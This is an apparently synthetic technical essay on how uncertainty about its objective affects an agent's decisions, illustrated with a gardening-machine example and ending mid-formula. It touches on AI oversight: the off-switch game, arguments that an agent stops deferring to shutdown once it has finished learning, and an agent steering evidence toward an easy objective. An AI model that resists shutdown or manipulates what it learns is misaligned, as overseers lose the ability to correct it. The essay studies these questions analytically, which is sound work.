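# When an agent's uncertainty about its objective changes what it should do

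## What it means for an agent to be uncertain about its objective

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of an objective, and an objective is a function that scores how good each outcome is. In most of the theory, the agent knows its objective, even if it doesn't know where the obstacles are or whether it will rain. Under objective uncertainty, the agent instead has a list of candidate objectives, gives each one a probability of being right, and has to act without knowing which one is.

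An agent that is uncertain about its objective should often act just as it would with a known one. If it maximizes expected value and can learn nothing about which candidate objective is right, it does exactly what it would do if the probability-weighted average of the candidates were its known objective. Uncertainty gives the agent a reason to act differently, such as by being more cautious or asking more questions, only when the decision problem has some further feature, such as a way to learn which candidate is right.

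For example, an owner might go abroad for a year and leave a gardening machine in charge of a row of old apple trees close to the house. The machine can fell the trees, thin them or leave them alone. The owner cares either about light in the rooms or about the apples, but didn't say which. The machine assigns each possibility a probability of one half and cannot contact the owner.

### States, actions and policies

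The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of a decision problem that unfolds over time. It has a set of states. A state records everything about the world that affects what happens next and how good things are, such as which trees are standing, how healthy they are, and what month it is. In each state the agent picks an action, and a transition distribution gives the probability of each next state (a thinned tree usually recovers, but a storm may bring it down). "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the world got there.

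A reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each step, and a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A function that scores whole outcomes instead is usually called a utility function. Both functions are objectives.

A policy is a rule that says what the agent does after each possible history of observations. In an ordinary MDP the agent sees the state, so a policy need only look at the current one. To get the expected value of a policy, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The optimal policy is the one that makes this sum largest:

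$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2021) splits this model into the environment, which consists of the states, actions and transitions, and the goal, which consists of the reward function and its discount factor. He separates the two because an agent learns about them in different ways. An agent with unlimited data can learn the environment, but to learn the goal it also needs some assumption about how goals show up in behavior.

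In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he gave the example of a pattern of spikes in someone's neurons that reliably predicts what the person does next. Observation can establish that the spikes cause the behavior. But the spikes might be the anticipation of ice cream, in which case they represent something the person wants, or they might be the trigger for a tic that the person dislikes and can't stop. Watching for longer doesn't show which it is. Similarly, the gardening machine can measure exactly how much light the trees block without learning whether light is what matters.

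### Adding a hidden objective

We can model uncertainty about the objective with a variable $\theta$ that identifies the correct candidate, and write the reward as $R(s,a;\theta)$. In the garden, $\theta$ has two possible values, "light" and "fruit". The agent starts with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to these values before it has observed anything. It never sees $\theta$, and it doesn't see a running score either, since a score would be evidence about $\theta$.

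An agent that is uncertain about its objective still has a fixed aim, which is to do well by whichever candidate objective is right. Only its estimate of what that involves changes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot that watches people in the morning and can infer that they want coffee. The robot should want the people to get coffee rather than want coffee for itself.

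We can treat $\theta$ as one more fact about the state of the world. If the garden has three possible states (trees standing, thinned or felled) and there are two candidate objectives, the combined problem has six states. The agent sees the trees but not the objective, which never changes.

A problem in which the agent sees only part of the state is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the theory of these is decades old. The agent receives observations whose probabilities may depend on the hidden part. After each one it updates by Bayes' rule, so that for a history $h$ and a new observation $o$

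$$P(\theta\mid h,o)\;\propto\;P(o\mid h,\theta)\,P(\theta\mid h)$$

The agent's posterior is the set of probabilities it holds after taking an observation into account. By a classic theorem, the agent can act optimally using only its posterior over the hidden state, without the rest of the history. When the agent fully observes the state of the world and only the reward is hidden, it needs only the current state and its posterior over $\theta$. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) studies this case.

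Much of the literature adds a human who knows $\theta$. In an assistance game, a human and an agent share an objective that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the first version, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and proved that finding the best pair of policies for the two players reduces to a POMDP. Its number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of candidate objectives, as in the garden. If the human's policy is fixed, the problem simplifies further to a single-agent POMDP with the human as part of the environment, a result that *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits to Shah and colleagues. But a person who is deliberately teaching the agent doesn't follow a fixed policy, because they will say less once the agent has understood. What the agent observes then depends on what it already believes, and Hadfield-Menell points out that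 an ordinary POMDP cannot represent this.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives a recent statement of the setting, in which both players know a joint prior over the starting state and the objective. Under a joint prior, the state of the world can be evidence about the objective. If the shed is full of ladders and apple crates, for example, the assistant should assign a higher probability to "fruit". The notation in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, barely distinguishes uncertainty about the state from uncertainty about the objective. The human sees a hidden "state of the world", and the assistant sees only what the human does.

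So uncertainty about the objective needs no new decision theory, because it is uncertainty about a hidden state that appears in the reward function. This reformulation doesn't solve the spikes-and-ice-cream problem, though. An engineer can calibrate a rain sensor against actual rain, but $P(o\mid h,\theta)$, the probability that the owner says or does something given what the owner really wants, rests partly on assumption. If the assumption is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong thing even if it applies Bayes' rule correctly.

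### What counts as changing behavior

Define the average objective as the mean of the candidates, weighted by their prior probabilities:

$$\bar R(s,a)=\sum_{\theta}P(\theta)\,R(s,a;\theta)$$

We say that uncertainty changes behavior when no policy that is optimal for an agent certain that the average objective $\bar R$ is right is also optimal for the real problem, where $\theta$ is hidden. This definition allows for ties, where a problem has more than one optimal policy. The comparison covers the whole policy, including what the agent would do after observations it may never make.

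Whether uncertainty about the objective changes what an agent should do can greatly affect how much computation planning requires. Planners can solve an MDP in time that grows polynomially with its size. POMDPs belong to a much harder class. They are PSPACE-complete, and no polynomial-time method for them is known. If the uncertainty doesn't change what the agent should do and the agent can fully observe the world, the designer can solve an MDP instead of a POMDP.

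Here are some values for the garden, with leaving the trees alone set to zero.

| Action | If the owner wants light | If the owner wants fruit | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Thin | +6 | −2 | +2 |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent certain of the average objective would thin the trees. Because the uncertain machine has only one decision to make and cannot reach the owner, its uncertainty doesn't change what it should do, and it should thin them too.

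People often confuse whether uncertainty changes what an agent should do with two other questions. The first is whether the agent does worse for not knowing its objective. In the garden example, it does. A machine that knew would fell the trees for an owner who wants light, which is worth 10, and leave them for one who wants fruit, which is worth 0, for an average of 5. The uncertain machine thins the trees and gets 2. The second is whether the agent would act differently if someone told it the objective. It would, whichever objective it was told, because thinning isn't the best action under either candidate. The machine behaves exactly like one with no doubts, even though the answer to both questions is yes.

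Ignorance can also change what an agent does without lowering its payoff. If the machine can phone an owner who answers truthfully, and the call itself doesn't reduce its payoff, it calls, does what the owner wants and gets 5 on average. It loses nothing by starting out ignorant, but it behaves differently from an agent certain of the average objective, which would thin the trees whatever the owner said. The amount an agent loses through ignorance is therefore a poor guide to whether ignorance changes its behavior.

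Asking what the agent would do if it were told its objective is still a useful quick check. If one course of action is best under every candidate objective, it is also best under their average and best for an agent that doesn't know which objective is right, so no further analysis is needed. For example, if the trees were rotten and leaning over the bedroom, the machine could fell them without considering the apples.

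The benchmark is the average over the candidate objectives, not the most likely one. If the probability of "light" rises to 55%, a machine that acts only on the most likely objective will fell the trees, which has an expected value of 1, even though thinning them has an expected value of 2.4.

### Where the idea came from

King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food and daughter turned to gold too. Van Roy (2025) observes in *Reward Learning*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that the story could have ended well if the genie had been aware of its uncertainty about what the king wanted and had asked, "are you really sure? even food?"

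Daniel Dewey turned this kind of awareness into a decision rule in 2011. He was worried that agents built to maximize a reward signal would end up working against the people who built them, and proposed "value learners" instead, which start without knowing their utility function. A forum post, *Value learners & wireheading*, explains the rule in plain words. The agent considers every possible future history $h$ of its actions and observations, and weighs each one by how likely its action is to bring it about. It scores that history with the probabilities over utility functions that it would hold if the history came to pass:

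$$\arg\max_a \sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

Replacing $P(U\mid h)$ with today's $P(U)$ reduces the rule to maximizing the average of the candidate utility functions. Dewey's agent can therefore act differently from an agent that maximizes this average only because its probabilities would change with $h$.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent unsure of its objective can gain by letting a human switch it off, provided it treats the human's decision as evidence about that objective. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the paper, built a general proposal on this idea in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As Rohin Shah summarizes it in his AI alignment newsletter, the machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out unsure what they are, and its ultimate source of information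 about them should be human behavior.

Others doubt that uncertainty gives an agent a reason, or at least a dependable one, to let people switch it off. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that the agent will eventually learn all it can and from then on act like any agent with a fixed objective. Ryan Carey showed that the benefit can vanish when the agent's beliefs about the reward are wrong, which is when a person would most want a working off switch. Shah replies that both objections apply only if the beliefs are wrong, because an agent that has learned everything correctly should already know that people don't like being killed.

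The two camps agree on more of the mathematics than their argument suggests. *The Off-Switch Game* says that an agent in an MDP can ignore uncertainty about its reward if it cannot learn more about it, and Yudkowsky's objection applies the same fact to an agent that has finished learning. They disagree about how much the agent will have left to learn and how far to trust its model of the people it learns from.

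*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises a more basic objection, to the assistance game setting as a whole. An assistance game represents uncertainty about which utility function a person has, and so assumes that the person has one. If some human values cannot be measured against each other at all, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no value of $\theta$ is the right one, and the objection cannot be answered within the setting.

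### The order of the checks

For someone who accepts the setting and has a decision problem, a sensible first step is to find the best policy for the average objective, because every later comparison uses it and it is quite often the answer. The next step is to look for anything the agent could observe whose probability differs between the candidate objectives, and to ask whether seeing it could change the choice. If such an observation will arrive only later, the remaining step is to check whether acting now would remove options the agent will want by then, as felling the trees would.

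A human who can approve or stop the action is a special source of information and needs a separate check, which should cover what happens when the human makes mistakes, knows less than the agent, or can be consulted only by using time or other resources. The next check is whether the agent can influence what it will learn, since it may then be able to steer the evidence toward an objective that is easy to satisfy. The last check is on the decision rule. For example, an agent that guards against the worst case does not average over possible objectives, so it can depart from the benchmark even when it has nothing to learn and nobody to ask.

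If one of these checks reveals an effect, the remaining practical questions are how long it will last as the agent learns and whether any existing system shows it.

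## Replacing the candidate objectives with their average

A short proof shows that an agent that can learn nothing about its objective should act on the average objective. But the proof relies on several assumptions, any of which can fail in a real decision problem.

Suppose the gardening machine works for a different owner, who either wants timber from the trees (probability 0.6) or wants the trees kept (probability 0.4). It still cannot contact the owner.

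| Action | If the owner wants timber | If the owner wants the trees kept | Average objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Thin | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Leave | 0 | +4 | +1.6 |

The machine should again thin the trees. Thinning isn't the best action under either candidate objective, but it has the highest expected value. A machine that was certain the three actions were worth 2, 3 and 1.6 would also thin them.

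For a single decision, that arithmetic proves the result. When an agent acts many times, its actions affect what it sees later, and its probabilities could change along the way. The proof has to show that this doesn't let the agent behave differently.

### The proof

An observation is informative if its probability differs between the candidate objectives. The claim is that if an agent maximizes expected value and none of its available policies can produce an informative observation, its optimal policies are exactly those of an agent certain that the average objective is right.

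Start with the value of a policy $\pi$. Since the agent doesn't know $\theta$, this is an average over the candidates as well as over chance events:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t;\theta)\,\Big|\,\pi,\theta\right]$$

The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so we can take one time step at a time. At step $t$ the agent has a history $h_t$, which includes the current state, and it picks its action using only that history. We can average over $\theta$ first, holding the history fixed, and then average over histories. While the history is fixed, the only unknown in $R(s_t,a_t;\theta)$ is $\theta$, and its probabilities are the agent's posterior. We can therefore replace the reward with its expectation given the history so far:

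$$\hat R(h_t,a_t)=\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid h_t)\,R(s_t,a_t;\theta)$$

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \hat R(h_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right]$$

Even an agent that learns acts on an average of the candidate objectives, but the weights depend on what it has seen, and a good policy takes that into account in advance.

Now suppose that no policy produces an informative observation. Every history is then equally probable under every candidate. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the same number, and after rescaling so that they add up to 1, the agent is back at its prior. So $P(\theta\mid h_t)=P(\theta)$ for every history, and $\hat R$ is just the average objective $\bar R$:

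$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \bar R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\right]$$

The right-hand side is the value of $\pi$ to an agent certain of $\bar R$. The two agents give every policy the same value, so they have the same optimal policies. If the owner stays away for ten years and sends no message, the machine's probabilities in the tenth year are still 0.6 and 0.4, and it should still plan by the right-hand column of the table.

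The argument also works for a utility function that scores whole histories. The agent then averages once, at the end, instead of at every step.

### What the proof assumes

The first formula assumes that the agent ranks policies by expected value. If the agent instead ranks them by their worst case, the first formula is different and the later steps don't follow.

The formula also uses a fixed prior, $P(\theta)$. If the machine's work could change what the owner wants, for example by getting the owner used to a sunny garden, $P(\theta)$ would depend on the policy and there would be no single average to maximize.

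Next, $\theta$ may affect only the reward, not how the world responds to the agent or what the agent observes. This condition fails if, for example, owners who want their trees kept sometimes hammer steel nails into the trunks. Cutting then has different physical results under the two candidates, and a broken saw is evidence about the objective.

When part of the world is also hidden, the simple version of the result requires that part to be independent of $\theta$. Suppose the machine cannot tell sound trees from rotten ones, and owners who want their trees kept tend to have sound ones. Because objective and tree condition are correlated, the machine has to average over combinations of the two, rather than average the objectives first and account for rot afterwards. This holds even if it never finds out whether the trees are sound.

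The condition about observations applies to every policy the agent could follow, including ones that look pointless under the average objective. An uncertain machine might gain by walking to the shed to look for apple crates, though a machine certain of the average would never make the trip. Checking only what the machine would see while thinning is therefore not enough to establish that it has nothing to learn.

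### Ramachandran and Amir's theorem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the averaging result "well known" and give no proof. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) published a proof in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring a reward function from behavior. Their agent watches an expert, uses Bayes' rule to get a distribution over the reward functions the expert might have, and then chooses its own policy. The agent has finished learning by the time it acts, so its posterior takes the place of the prior in the proof above.

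They measured how bad a policy is by its shortfall in each state, meaning the value an agent that knew the reward could get from there minus the value the policy gets. To combine the shortfalls into one number they used a $p$-norm:

$$L^p(R,\pi)=\lVert V^*(R)-V^\pi(R)\rVert_p$$

With $p=1$, this is the sum of the shortfalls, and with $p=2$, it is the square root of the sum of their squares. According to their theorem, the optimal policy for the mean reward function minimizes the expected loss for every $p$.

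The first part of their proof is sound. For a fixed policy, the value of a state is a linear function of the rewards, so its expectation equals its value under the mean reward function. The optimal policy for the mean therefore has the highest expected value in every state. The best achievable value $V^*$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the same policy also minimizes the expected shortfall from $V^*$ in every state. That proves the theorem for $p=1$, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

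The last step, from the individual states to any norm, fails for $p>1$. Consider a machine that may start in either a front or a back garden and has two equally likely candidate objectives, A and B. These are its shortfalls:

| Choice | If A is right | If B is right | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin the front | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Cut the front | 0 | 11 | 5.5 |
| Thin the back | 0 | 10 | 5 |
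| Cut the back | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |

The optimal policy for the mean objective is to thin both gardens. This policy has a shortfall of 10 in exactly one garden whichever candidate is right, so its loss under the 2-norm is always 10. A policy that thins the front and cuts the back has shortfalls of 10 and 11 if A is right, which combine to about 14.9, and none if B is right. Its expected loss is lower, at about 7.4, even though its average total shortfall is higher (10.5 against 10). The 2-norm of two shortfalls under the same candidate is less than their sum, so concentrating mistakes under one candidate can lower the expected loss.

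This doesn't affect an agent that maximizes expected value, which needs only the sound part. Ramachandran and Amir also used the 1-norm to measure policy loss in their experiments, on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states. They wanted to use the theorem so that their agent could sample from a distribution of reward functions, take the mean and solve one ordinary MDP, instead of searching for the policy with the lowest expected loss over the whole distribution.

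### Uncertainty that has no effect

The same shortcut causes trouble for anyone who gave an agent uncertainty hoping to make it careful. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a robot that treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted. In the main example, the designer considered only grass and dirt paths and forgot about lava. The robot infers that her reward function provides almost no information about lava, since any value for lava would have produced the same behavior on her maps.

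"Inverse Reward Design" points out in an appendix that maximizing expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve". The robot would score lava at the mean of its possible values and drive across it whenever that mean made the shorter route worthwhile. The robot in the paper therefore uses a pessimistic decision rule instead.

michaelcohen (2023), in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, suggests that people who expect an unsure agent to act conservatively are really thinking of how much it expects to learn, not of how unsure it is. Rohin Shah agreed in the comments.

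### Rewards the agent cannot perceive

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent receives a reward signal at every step. The gardening machine doesn't, and neither does someone in Dominica who donates to a malaria charity and never sees the result. Vanessa Kosoy uses the donor as an example in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, an essay on agents whose reward depends on things they don't directly observe.

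One could give such an agent a substitute signal equal to the expected value of the true reward given what it has seen. This is the $\hat R$ of the proof, and as Kosoy notes, it preserves the expected utility of every policy. It doesn't preserve Bayesian regret, a standard measure of how well a learning algorithm does. Regret is how much less the agent gets on average than a reference agent that knows the true environment from the start. In the garden, a reference machine would do what the owner wants and get 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6 on average. Thinning gets 3, so its regret is 4.6. If we replace the reward with its average, the reference machine has to use the average as well, so it also thins. The regret drops to zero, although the owner is no better off.

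The agent can therefore safely use the average to choose a policy, but the average is misleading as a measure of how much the agent loses by not knowing its objective. Using the average can also slow planning, because a reward that depends on the whole history may be much more complicated than the one it replaced.

Kosoy gives an example in which two hypotheses recommend different actions but no experiment could distinguish them. She compares it to caring about a Flying Spaghetti Monster when the world would look the same with or without one. An agent with such an objective always meets the averaging result's condition. To make learning possible, she restricts rewards to those that depend on what the agent could observe by interacting with the world. She proves that for any such reward, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of it. For instance, a robot that has to sort gold and silver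 balls by weight may not know which metal is heavier, but it can weigh one. Until it does, it can't perceive its reward, even though it can see every ball. Because such an experiment exists, a designer can't simply replace the candidate objectives with their prior average.

### Acting on the most probable objective

As with the earlier owner, acting only on the most probable objective gives a worse choice than averaging. The machine would cut, for an expected value of 2 instead of 3. Its choice would also depend on how the designer divides up the candidates. Suppose the designer splits "wants timber" into "wants timber to sell" and "wants timber to burn", each with a probability of 0.3 and the same values as before. "Wants the trees kept" is now the most probable candidate at 0.4, so the machine leaves the trees alone, even though nothing about the owner has changed. The split doesn't change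 the average, so a machine that averages still thins.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless argue for using the most probable reward function rather than the mean. Their example has five states in a row, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left otherwise, and the other returns it to the left end. The best policy is to head right from every state. They gave the agent data showing the best action in every state, but the policy computed from the posterior mean kept the agent at the left end once it was there. The most probable reward function produced the correct policy.

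The trouble here comes from the posterior, so this is not a counterexample to the averaging result. The agent's model allows for an expert who makes mistakes, so reward functions under which the expert was wrong keep some probability and pull the mean toward them. Choi and Kim show that a given policy is optimal under exactly the reward functions that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, and any average of such functions satisfies them too. So if the agent had been sure that the expert was right everywhere, its mean reward function would have made the expert's policy optimal.

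In their tests on a 24-by-24 grid with 36 unknown reward weights, policies based on the mean lost 2.21 in value on average, while policies based on the most probable reward function lost 0.16. Both used the same prior and the same model of the expert. With 144 weights the losses were much closer, at 0.54 and 0.45. An exact mean from a correct model can't do worse in expectation, so the gap must come from a wrong model of the expert, an inaccurate estimate of the mean, or chance, since they averaged over only ten sets of training data. The first two are common in practice, so a designer who distrusts the agent's posterior has some reason to distrust its mean.

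### How the candidates are scaled against each other

The average also requires the candidates' numbers to be in the same units, and that is harder to arrange than it sounds. Multiplying all of a candidate's values by ten makes no difference to an agent that is certain of that candidate, because the best action is still the best. It makes a large difference to the average:

| Values used | Cut | Thin | Leave | Best action |
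|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 3 | 1.6 | Thin |
| "Kept" values × 10 | −34 | 13.8 | 16 | Leave |
| "Timber" values × 10 | 56 | 19.2 | 1.6 | Cut |

The probabilities are the same in every row. Multiplying the "kept" values by ten has the same effect on the choice as raising that candidate's probability from 0.4 to about 0.87, so careful work on the prior is wasted if the scales are arbitrary. Adding a constant to all of a candidate's values is harmless, since it raises every action's average equally. (If the constant goes on every time step, the policies also have to run for the same length of time.)

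Boutilier (2003) raised this problem for software that makes decisions for users whose preferences are only partly known. Such software computes an "expected expected utility" by averaging first over outcomes and then over possible utility functions. Each utility function can be written in several equivalent ways, and the decision depends on which one the programmer chose.

Philosophers call this the problem of intertheoretic comparisons. Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right might rate each option by its choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons a theory gives for choosing it, and then maximize the average weighted by their confidence in each theory. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this as the default approach in *Moral Uncertainty*. The formula is the same as for the average objective, with theories in place of candidates. Lehman and Ecoffet make the connection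 explicit in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, using an MDP with a choiceworthiness function for each theory instead of a single reward function.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins describes a lottery winner who has 40% confidence in a theory that rates giving to an effective malaria charity at 1,000 and giving to family at 10, and 60% confidence in a theory that rates them at 40 and 60. Weighted by confidence, giving to the charity averages 424 and giving to family averages 40. But if the first theory fixes only the ratios between differences in value, which is the most that many theories fix, we can divide its numbers by 100 without changing the theory. Giving to family then averages about 36, and giving to the charity averages 28.

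An obvious fix is to rescale each candidate so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In the garden, cutting then scores 0.6, thinning about 0.55 and leaving 0.4, so the machine cuts. But the result depends on which options are listed. If we add burning the trees down, worth −10 to either owner, the scores become 0.6 for cutting, about 0.76 for thinning and 0.7 for leaving, so adding an option the machine would never take makes it switch to thinning. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a related method, variance voting, which equalizes the variance of each theory's values instead of the range. With the original three options, the machine also cuts under variance voting.

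*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about agents unsure of their own utility function, discusses what the functions should cover. If an agent can choose only between one guaranteed world and a lottery over many others, only two numbers from each function matter: the value of the guaranteed world and the expected value of the lottery. Any method that compares functions across all imaginable worlds therefore lets many irrelevant values influence the scale.

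Makins suggests getting the numbers instead by asking how much the person would want each option if a given theory were true, which puts all the answers on the scale of that person's desires. A similar solution works for the garden if the designer can find something that matters equally to the owner under both candidates. If 100 euros would be worth the same to an owner who wants timber as to one who wants the trees kept, the designer can express both columns in euros. That equal worth is an assumption about the owner that the machine cannot check by watching the trees.

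The designer may not need an exact answer, though. With the original three options, thinning stays best if we multiply the "kept" values by any number between about 0.81 and 4.5. A designer who is confident that the true ratio lies in that range can let the machine thin without finding the exact ratio.

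## Checking whether an observation could change the choice

The averaging result applies only to an agent that can't learn anything about its objective. If the gardening machine can ask a neighbor or look in the shed, its probabilities may change, but it gains from an observation only if some possible result would make another action better than the one it would have taken anyway.

### Good's theorem

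In 1957, the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct given its evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in a 1967 note, proving that an agent that can make a free observation before choosing expects to do at least as well as if it chose straight away. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) lists several people who had the idea earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

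The theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected value and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then take the best action. It also assumes that the observation uses no resources and affects nothing except the agent's probabilities.

Let $U(a,\theta)$ be the value of action $a$ when $\theta$ is the right objective, and let $o$ stand for a possible result of the observation. Choosing now is worth

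$$\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$$

and observing first is worth

$$\sum_o P(o)\,\max_a\sum_\theta P(\theta\mid o)\,U(a,\theta)$$

To compare them, define $g(o,a)=\sum_\theta P(o,\theta)\,U(a,\theta)$, which is the part of action $a$'s expected value that comes from cases where the result is $o$. Since $P(o)P(\theta\mid o)=P(o,\theta)$, the theorem becomes

$$\sum_o\max_a g(o,a)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_o g(o,a)$$

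The left side is the value of observing first, and the right side is the value of choosing now. After observing, the agent can still ignore the result and take the action that looked best beforehand, which has the value on the right. Choosing the best action for each result is worth at least as much.

Expected utility is the same with and without a free observation exactly when one action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result. So the observation has positive value only if it could change the choice.

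Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that the conclusion is false without the theorem's assumptions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, illustrates one of them with a scene from an Abbott and Costello film. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott asks whether he is sure it's dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it earlier to check. The conclusion can also fail in games, according to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), because one player's actions can change what the others are likely to do. And some agents that don't maximize expected value can reasonably refuse free information.

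### What an answer is worth in the garden

The probability is 0.6 that the machine's owner wants timber and 0.4 that the owner wants the trees kept. If $p$ is the probability of "timber", the expected values are $20p-10$ for cutting, 3 for thinning and $4(1-p)$ for leaving the trees alone. Cutting beats thinning when $20p-10>3$, so the machine cuts if $p$ is above 0.65. Leaving beats thinning when $4(1-p)>3$, so it leaves the trees if $p$ is below 0.25. It thins if $p$ is between those values.

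Suppose a neighbor offers a hint about what the owner wants, and the hint is equally reliable whichever it is. This is what the machine should do at different levels of reliability:

| Hint is right | $p$ after "timber" | $p$ after "kept" | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 0.647: thin | 0.551: thin | 3 | 0 |
| 80% of the time | 0.857: cut | 0.273: thin | 5.32 | 2.32 |
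| Always | 1: cut | 0: leave | 7.6 | 4.6 |

With the 80% hint, the neighbor says "timber" with probability 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56, and the machine then cuts, for an expected value of about 7.14. The neighbor says "kept" with probability 0.44, and the machine then thins for 3, because $p$ is still slightly above 0.25. The average is 5.32, and all of the gain over 3 comes from the cases where the neighbor says "timber".

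The 55% hint is informative, but it has no value because the machine thins the trees whichever hint it gets. The machine therefore behaves exactly like one that is certain of the average objective. The hint starts to have value at an accuracy of about 55.3%, where "timber" can first make the machine cut. Above about 81.8%, "kept" also makes it leave the trees.

Skyrms explains the pattern with a graph of the best available expected value against the agent's probability. For the garden, the graph slopes down until $p$ reaches 0.25, runs flat at 3 until 0.65, and then rises steeply. An observation replaces the current probability with one of several possible ones, whose weighted average is the current probability. The expected value goes up if these probabilities lie on both sides of a corner, because the graph bends upward there, and stays the same if they all lie on one straight stretch.

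For a real problem, starting from the thresholds is often easier. The odds of "timber" are 1.5 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies them by how many times more probable the result is under "timber" than under "kept". To make the machine cut, a result must be at least 1.24 times as probable under "timber". To make it leave the trees, a result must be at least 4.5 times as probable under "kept". The 55% hint has a ratio of 1.22, just short of the first threshold, and the 80% hint has a ratio of 4, just short of the second. If the machine could see no result or combination of results with a large enough ratio, the designer can ignore them all.

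An accurate observation is useless if no result would change the choice. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. The value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so there is a 90% chance that she'd like it. Rob can hear whether she says yes or no, but the signal is wrong 2% of the time. After a "no", the chance that she'd like the hotel drops to about 16%. Rob should still book it, because she would gain 45 on average if she likes it and lose only 5 on average if she doesn't. Rob should also book it after a "yes", so hearing her answer can't improve the choice.

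Conversely, an observation that usually turns up nothing can be valuable. Suppose 60% of owners want timber, and 30% of those leave a sawmill contract in the shed. Owners who want their trees kept never do. The machine then finds a contract only 18% of the time. When it does, it cuts the trees, which is worth 10, instead of thinning them, which is worth 3. When it finds nothing, it thins as before, so a free search is worth 0.18 × 7 = 1.26.

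### An upper limit on what the agent can gain

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, defines the value of reward information for an agent in an MDP. It is the expected value of the best policy if someone tells the agent its objective at the start, minus the value of the best policy under the average objective:

$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_\pi V_\theta^\pi\right]-\max_\pi V_{\bar R}^\pi$$

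Here $V_\theta^\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ is right, and $V_{\bar R}^\pi$ is its value under the average objective. Turner proves in a few lines that this difference is never negative. A policy's value under the average reward is the average of its values under the candidates, so

$$\max_\pi V_{\bar R}^\pi=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[V_\theta^\pi\right]\le\mathbb{E}_\theta\left[\max_\pi V_\theta^\pi\right]$$

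The inequality holds because an agent that knows the objective can choose a different policy for each candidate. In the garden, the value of reward information is 7.6 − 3 = 4.6, which is also the regret from thinning.

No observation about the objective can be worth more than learning the objective exactly, since an agent that knows the objective gains nothing from further evidence about it. A designer can therefore rule out any observation that would lower the payoff by more than that value. If finding out anything about what the owner wants would lower the payoff by 5, which is more than that value here, the machine shouldn't try.

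The value of reward information is 4.6 even when the machine can't reach the owner, so the designer still has to check which answers the machine can get.

The gain also depends on which actions are available. If the machine has no saw that can fell a tree, its best response to a perfect answer is to thin for an owner who wants timber and leave the trees for one who wants them kept. That gives 3.4, compared with 3 without the answer, so the answer is worth 0.4 rather than 4.6. *Making Information More Valuable* (2022) finds that, outside special cases, reducing an agent's ability to react lowers the value of information to it. For a particular signal, however, removing an action can raise the value. If the machine can cut or leave the trees but not thin them, a perfect answer is worth 5.6, because without the answer the machine can no longer choose thinning as a safe compromise.

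### Acting in order to find out

So far the hints have simply arrived. Often the agent has to do something to get them, and then it needs to plan over its own future probabilities. Let $b$ be its current probabilities over the candidate objectives. The value of being in state $s$ with those probabilities is

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\left[\sum_\theta b(\theta)R(s,a;\theta)+\gamma\sum_o P(o\mid s,a,b)\,V(s',b')\right]$$

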